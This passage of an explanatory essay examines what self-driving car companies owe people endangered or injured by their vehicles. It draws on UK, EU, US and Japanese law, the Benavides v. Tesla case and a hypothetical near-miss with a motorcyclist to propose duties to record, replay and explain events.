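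These powers are not yet in force. Wright, Argo and Machin (2026), in *UK Government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, point out that almost all of the Act depends on secondary legislation, and the government collected evidence on the details until March 2026. Even when the powers take effect, inspectors will be allowed, but not required, to investigate a near-miss.

The government proposes to model the inspectors on Britain's accident investigation branches for air, rail and sea, according to *Beyond the green light*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. TRL's *Post-Incident Investigation Framework* covers which incidents to report and how quickly, and sets out roles for the regulator, an independent investigating authority, the police, the maker and the operator.

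### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will make it easier for an injured person to prove a case against a maker. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a car sold before then generally stays under the older rules. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

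The Directive deals with the maker's control of the evidence in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable way.
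3. If the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the maker does disclose it but proof is still excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

As an example of such difficulty, the Directive's introduction describes a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove a causal link. Suppose the car had hit the motorcyclist. He could show that he didn't swerve and that the car came 0.7 m into his lane. If the court accepted that a defect was likely, he wouldn't have to explain why the network selected a 1.5 m shift. The maker would have to show that the car was not defective, perhaps by proving that no safer path was available. This would be much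 easier for a maker that had kept the recording and the model, so the presumption also gives makers a reason to keep good records.

A near-miss alone gives a rider no claim, because the Directive requires damage. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a rider with diagnosed trauma might have a claim, but one who was only badly frightened would not.

### The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act

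Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but it doesn't appear to cover a steering decision.

Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes based on output from certain listed high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. The list does not include driving a car. Its closest entry covers safety components used in managing road traffic, and Article 86 expressly excludes that entry.

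The Act also leaves most requirements for AI in cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws. Only a few of its articles apply directly to systems covered by those laws, and Article 86 is not one of them. The Commission must take some of the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules, so it could still introduce related duties that way.

Finally, the wording is written for cases in which somebody uses a system's output to make a decision, as when a bank employee refuses a loan after seeing a credit score. In the fallen-load case, the car acted on the output directly and nobody made a separate decision.

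The motorcyclist might do better with the EU's data protection law, which lets people request copies of their personal data, normally within a month. If the camera images show his number plate, they probably count as his data. They could show how close the car came, but not what the network planned.

### How the data came out in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In the United States, an injured person obtains a maker's data mainly by suing. During discovery, the stage before a trial, each side must hand over relevant evidence that the other requests. Getting the data this way can be difficult, as it was in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

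On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the data and video the car had recorded in the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it didn't have them. The lawyers then hired a forensic expert, who recovered the evidence and showed that Tesla had received it. The lawyers accused the company of hiding or losing the evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought the data were there.

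In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Its share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages were excessive.

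The jury could divide responsibility without knowing why Autopilot's software had responded as it did. But more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the plaintiffs needed an expert to find data that Tesla said it didn't have. The motorcyclist in the near-miss would struggle even to bring a case, because without an injury he has little to sue for.

### Japan's inquiry and its near-miss data

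In August 2021, an automated bus hit a person in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo. Suda of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the inquiry into the accident, later described its difficulties to a government working group, whose minutes appear in the Digital Agency's *Sub-Working Group on Social Rules for automated driving vehicles* (2024). The inquiry had no legal powers, so it needed people's consent to question them, and it could not get consent from the victim or the traffic guide. The record of the automated driving no longer existed. Suda said the inquiry had to rely partly on speculation, and he called for a body like the Japan Transport Safety Board, which is independent and can question those involved.

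At the same meeting, a government-backed design centre proposed collecting data on near-misses as well as crashes. Cars would send data after an unexpected action, an equipment failure or high acceleration. A simulation company would recreate the scene so that developers, insurers and researchers could study it. The proposal assumed nobody would use the data to establish legal responsibility.

Deciding what counts as a near-miss proved difficult. In May 2024 Hatano, a member of the group, reported on discussions between its secretariat and JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association. According to Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era* (2024), he provisionally defined a near-miss as a situation in which a car may depart from a preset safety margin. He warned that a recorder would miss situations nobody had foreseen, and that recording only the moment of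 the trigger might not show what had happened.

The fallen load illustrates his second warning. Suppose the safety margin for motorcyclists is 0.5 m. The gap fell below that after the car had shifted 1.1 m, about 0.7 s after it began to swerve. A recording that started then would show the car closing in on the rider but not the start of the swerve.

The group didn't agree on whether to make people cooperate with an inquiry. One member argued that compulsion has to be weighed against the chance that people will reveal more if they can speak freely.

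### An argument for a wider duty

The law mostly responds to injury. The argument for asking companies to do more goes like this:

1. A company owes the people whom its self-driving cars harm or endanger an account that lets others assign responsibility and prevent the event from happening again.
2. Such an account needs a record of the event, a test of what made the difference and a comparison with a standard of driving, but not a rule that a person can read.
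3. Companies can supply these things at a proportionate cost.
4. Companies should therefore supply them.

The motorcyclist did not choose to take part in the company's business and gained nothing from the passenger's journey. Usually only the company has the evidence needed to work out what went wrong. These are good reasons to think the company owes him an explanation.

It is reasonable to expect a company to explain why its car nearly hit a motorcyclist, even though a human driver can usually drive on without explaining himself. A human driver's mistake is mostly his own, but every car with the same software may repeat the mistake that this one made.

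The claim that an account needs no readable rule is also plausible. The record shows what the car did, and replaying the scene without the motorcyclist shows whether he affected the turn. With a safe distance of 0.5 m as the standard, this is enough to show that the car drove unsafely, because it came too close and would have done the same wherever he was riding. The replay is still needed even if the model states its own reasons.

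### If the company pays anyway

One objection is that a duty to explain only adds cost, because liability can compensate injured people and encourage repairs without it. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a self-driving car's insurer pay for injuries when the car causes an accident while driving itself. If companies and their insurers have to pay for every such injury, they have a financial reason to find and fix faults, and the injured person gets money without having to understand the car's neural network.

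This is a good argument for making compensation easy. An injured rider shouldn't have to wait for a replay before somebody pays for his treatment. But he still needs evidence that the car caused the accident, and the EU Directive also requires a defect, though the court can presume one. The motorcyclist in the near-miss gets nothing because he has no injury to claim for.

The financial incentive can also be too weak. Suppose that once a year, one of a company's cars swerves around a load with a motorcyclist alongside and, as in the earlier example, hits the rider one time in four. If the average payment is £1 million, the fault costs an average of £250,000 a year. If retraining and retesting the network costs £2 million, the savings on payments would take eight years to cover the expense, and the company might reasonably expect to replace the system before then. Bad publicity would strengthen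 the incentive, but only if the public learned about the fault. Even a company that fixed the fault at once would have no financial reason to warn competitors whose networks might have the same one.

### If the fleet is safe on average

Another objection is that regulators should look at overall results. If a company's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, money spent investigating one swerve might save more lives elsewhere.

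But a fault worth fixing can go unnoticed in overall results. Suppose a fleet injures people in 100 crashes a year, one of them because the network ignores motorcyclists. Fixing the fault would lower the expected number to 99. The total varies by about 10 from year to year by chance, so nobody could detect the improvement in the annual figures, but replaying a single near-miss could reveal the fault.

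The published American reports can't support the objection by themselves either. NHTSA says it did not design them to compare technologies like for like, and they don't include the distance each fleet has driven.

An average also doesn't settle what a company owes an individual. A hospital with an excellent survival rate still investigates when a surgeon operates on the wrong knee. The patient is entitled to know what happened, and the hospital's good record is a reason to expect it can prevent a repeat.

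### Secrets, privacy and cost

Companies can fairly object that a driving model is valuable, that the car's cameras film strangers, and that an investigation takes time. How serious these problems are depends on what the company has to hand over.

The motorcyclist doesn't need the network's weights. Telling him that the wheel turned 20 degrees both with and without him in the scene would reveal very little of commercial value. Investigators need more after an injury, but an independent laboratory could run the tests on the company's premises and publish only the results.

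Privacy requires similar limits. The company could send the motorcyclist 14 seconds of video with everyone else blurred. It wouldn't have to reveal where the passenger was going. Investigators might need the original images, since blurring could change how the model responds.

Cost is the strongest objection to reporting every near-miss. In the earlier storage example, a million cars each recorded 150 near-misses a year. At NHTSA's estimate of $252.58 per report, reporting all of them would cost about $38 billion a year. NHTSA therefore had a good reason not to extend the order to all near-misses.

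It would be far cheaper to keep the recordings and analyse only those that somebody asks about. Suppose one near-miss in 10,000 leads to a request, and each request takes 20 hours to answer. At NHTSA's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, each would cost about $2,500, and 15,000 a year would cost $38 million, or $38 per car. Building the replay software would cost extra, although a company that trains driving models should already have much of it. The estimate depends heavily on the number of requests, so a regulator could start with a small trial.

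Companies may also record less if they expect lawyers to use the recordings against them. Japan's proposal and Britain's Act are both meant to separate preventing crashes from assigning blame. This works well for near-misses, where there is usually no claim to pursue. After an injury, it would be wrong to keep the original recording from the injured person merely because a safety investigator also needs it. A fair compromise would protect what engineers tell investigators in confidence but let courts see the recording and the results of the replay.

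### What to ask for after each kind of event

A near-miss, an injury crash and a repeated pattern justify different demands. The demands marked "inferred" in this table follow from the argument above, but no law cited here requires them. Their deadlines are suggestions.

| Event | Who asks | What the company must do | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | The person endangered | Keep the recording; give him his part of it, the result of a replay without him and the safety margin the car should have kept | Keep for 60 days; answer within 30 days of a request | Inferred |
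| Near-miss | An inspector | Provide information and leave the evidence unaltered | Not fixed in the Act's text on these powers | British law, not yet in force |
| Near-miss | A body that collects safety data | Send enough data to recreate the scene, for prevention only | After the trigger; no fixed period | Proposal by Japan's Digital Architecture and Design Center |
| Injury crash | NHTSA | Report the crash if it meets the order's criteria | 5 days | US law |
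| Injury crash | The injured person, through a court | Disclose relevant evidence | The court decides | EU law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026; US law through discovery |
| Injury crash | An independent investigator | Preserve the data and the model; allow a full replay | Preserve at once; replay within 90 days | Inferred |
| Repeated pattern | NHTSA | Answer its questions; report any safety defect | NHTSA sets the date for answers; 5 working days to report a defect once the company has identified it | US law |
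| Repeated pattern | The regulator | Test many variations; compare possible fixes; publish a summary | Limit the risk at once; finish within 6 months | Inferred |

**After a near-miss**, the motorcyclist may need several weeks to find out which company operated the car, so a recording deleted after a few days would be of little use to him. In the storage example, keeping near-miss recordings for 60 days would take about 3.3 GB per car. He would give the company the time and place, and it could check that the images show his motorcycle.

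It could then tell him that the car moved 1.5 m to avoid a load and passed 10 cm from him, although it should have left at least 0.5 m. It would add that the car turned just as far when engineers reran the scene without him, so the 10 cm gap was luck. He could send this answer to the regulator.

The company can't reasonably be expected to train several new models after every near-miss to explain why the network had this tendency. If the car stored only compressed images, the replay might not reproduce the original turn, and the company should then admit that it can't tell whether he affected the steering. If nothing triggered a recording, there may be none to send.

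Suppose the rider had been 20 cm closer and the car had broken his leg. If he went to hospital, US rules would require the company to report the crash within five calendar days. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for five business days instead, which suggests that carmakers consider a quick first report practical. NHTSA refused, noting that companies can add information later.

The company should immediately preserve the model and everything else needed for a replay, because the next software update could replace the model. Within 90 days, an independent laboratory could replay the scene without the load, without the rider, and with the rider in other positions. The laboratory should also publish the assumptions behind any comparison with a careful driver. The rider should get the original recording without having to sue, because he needs it to decide whether to sue.

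Nobody could prove what he would have done if the car had swerved less. Investigators also couldn't normally trace the 1.5 m shift to particular clips among thousands of hours of training data.

**When a pattern appears.** US regulators already act on repeated events. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a self-driving company, after reviewing its crash reports and footage of several incidents. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), each crash involved how well the system changed lanes, responded to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or responded to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA could learn from the reports what the crashes had in common, but explaining why they happened takes further investigation.

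A regulator doesn't have to wait for several people to get hurt before acting on a fault in a learned system. The replay of the motorcyclist's near-miss suggests that the network ignores riders. If engineers then find, as in the earlier test, that the car passes too close in half of the rider positions, the fault is a pattern, even though only one such event has happened on the road. The company should limit the risk at once, for example by having a separate checker reject any path too close to a motorcyclist. If it can't, it may have to keep the cars off motorways.

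Within six months, the company should be able to train several versions of the network, compare them and show the regulator which change fixed the fault. It may still not find a single root cause, and it can't prove that the new network has no similar fault with cyclists or in heavy rain. The regulator should therefore keep collecting near-miss data after the fix.
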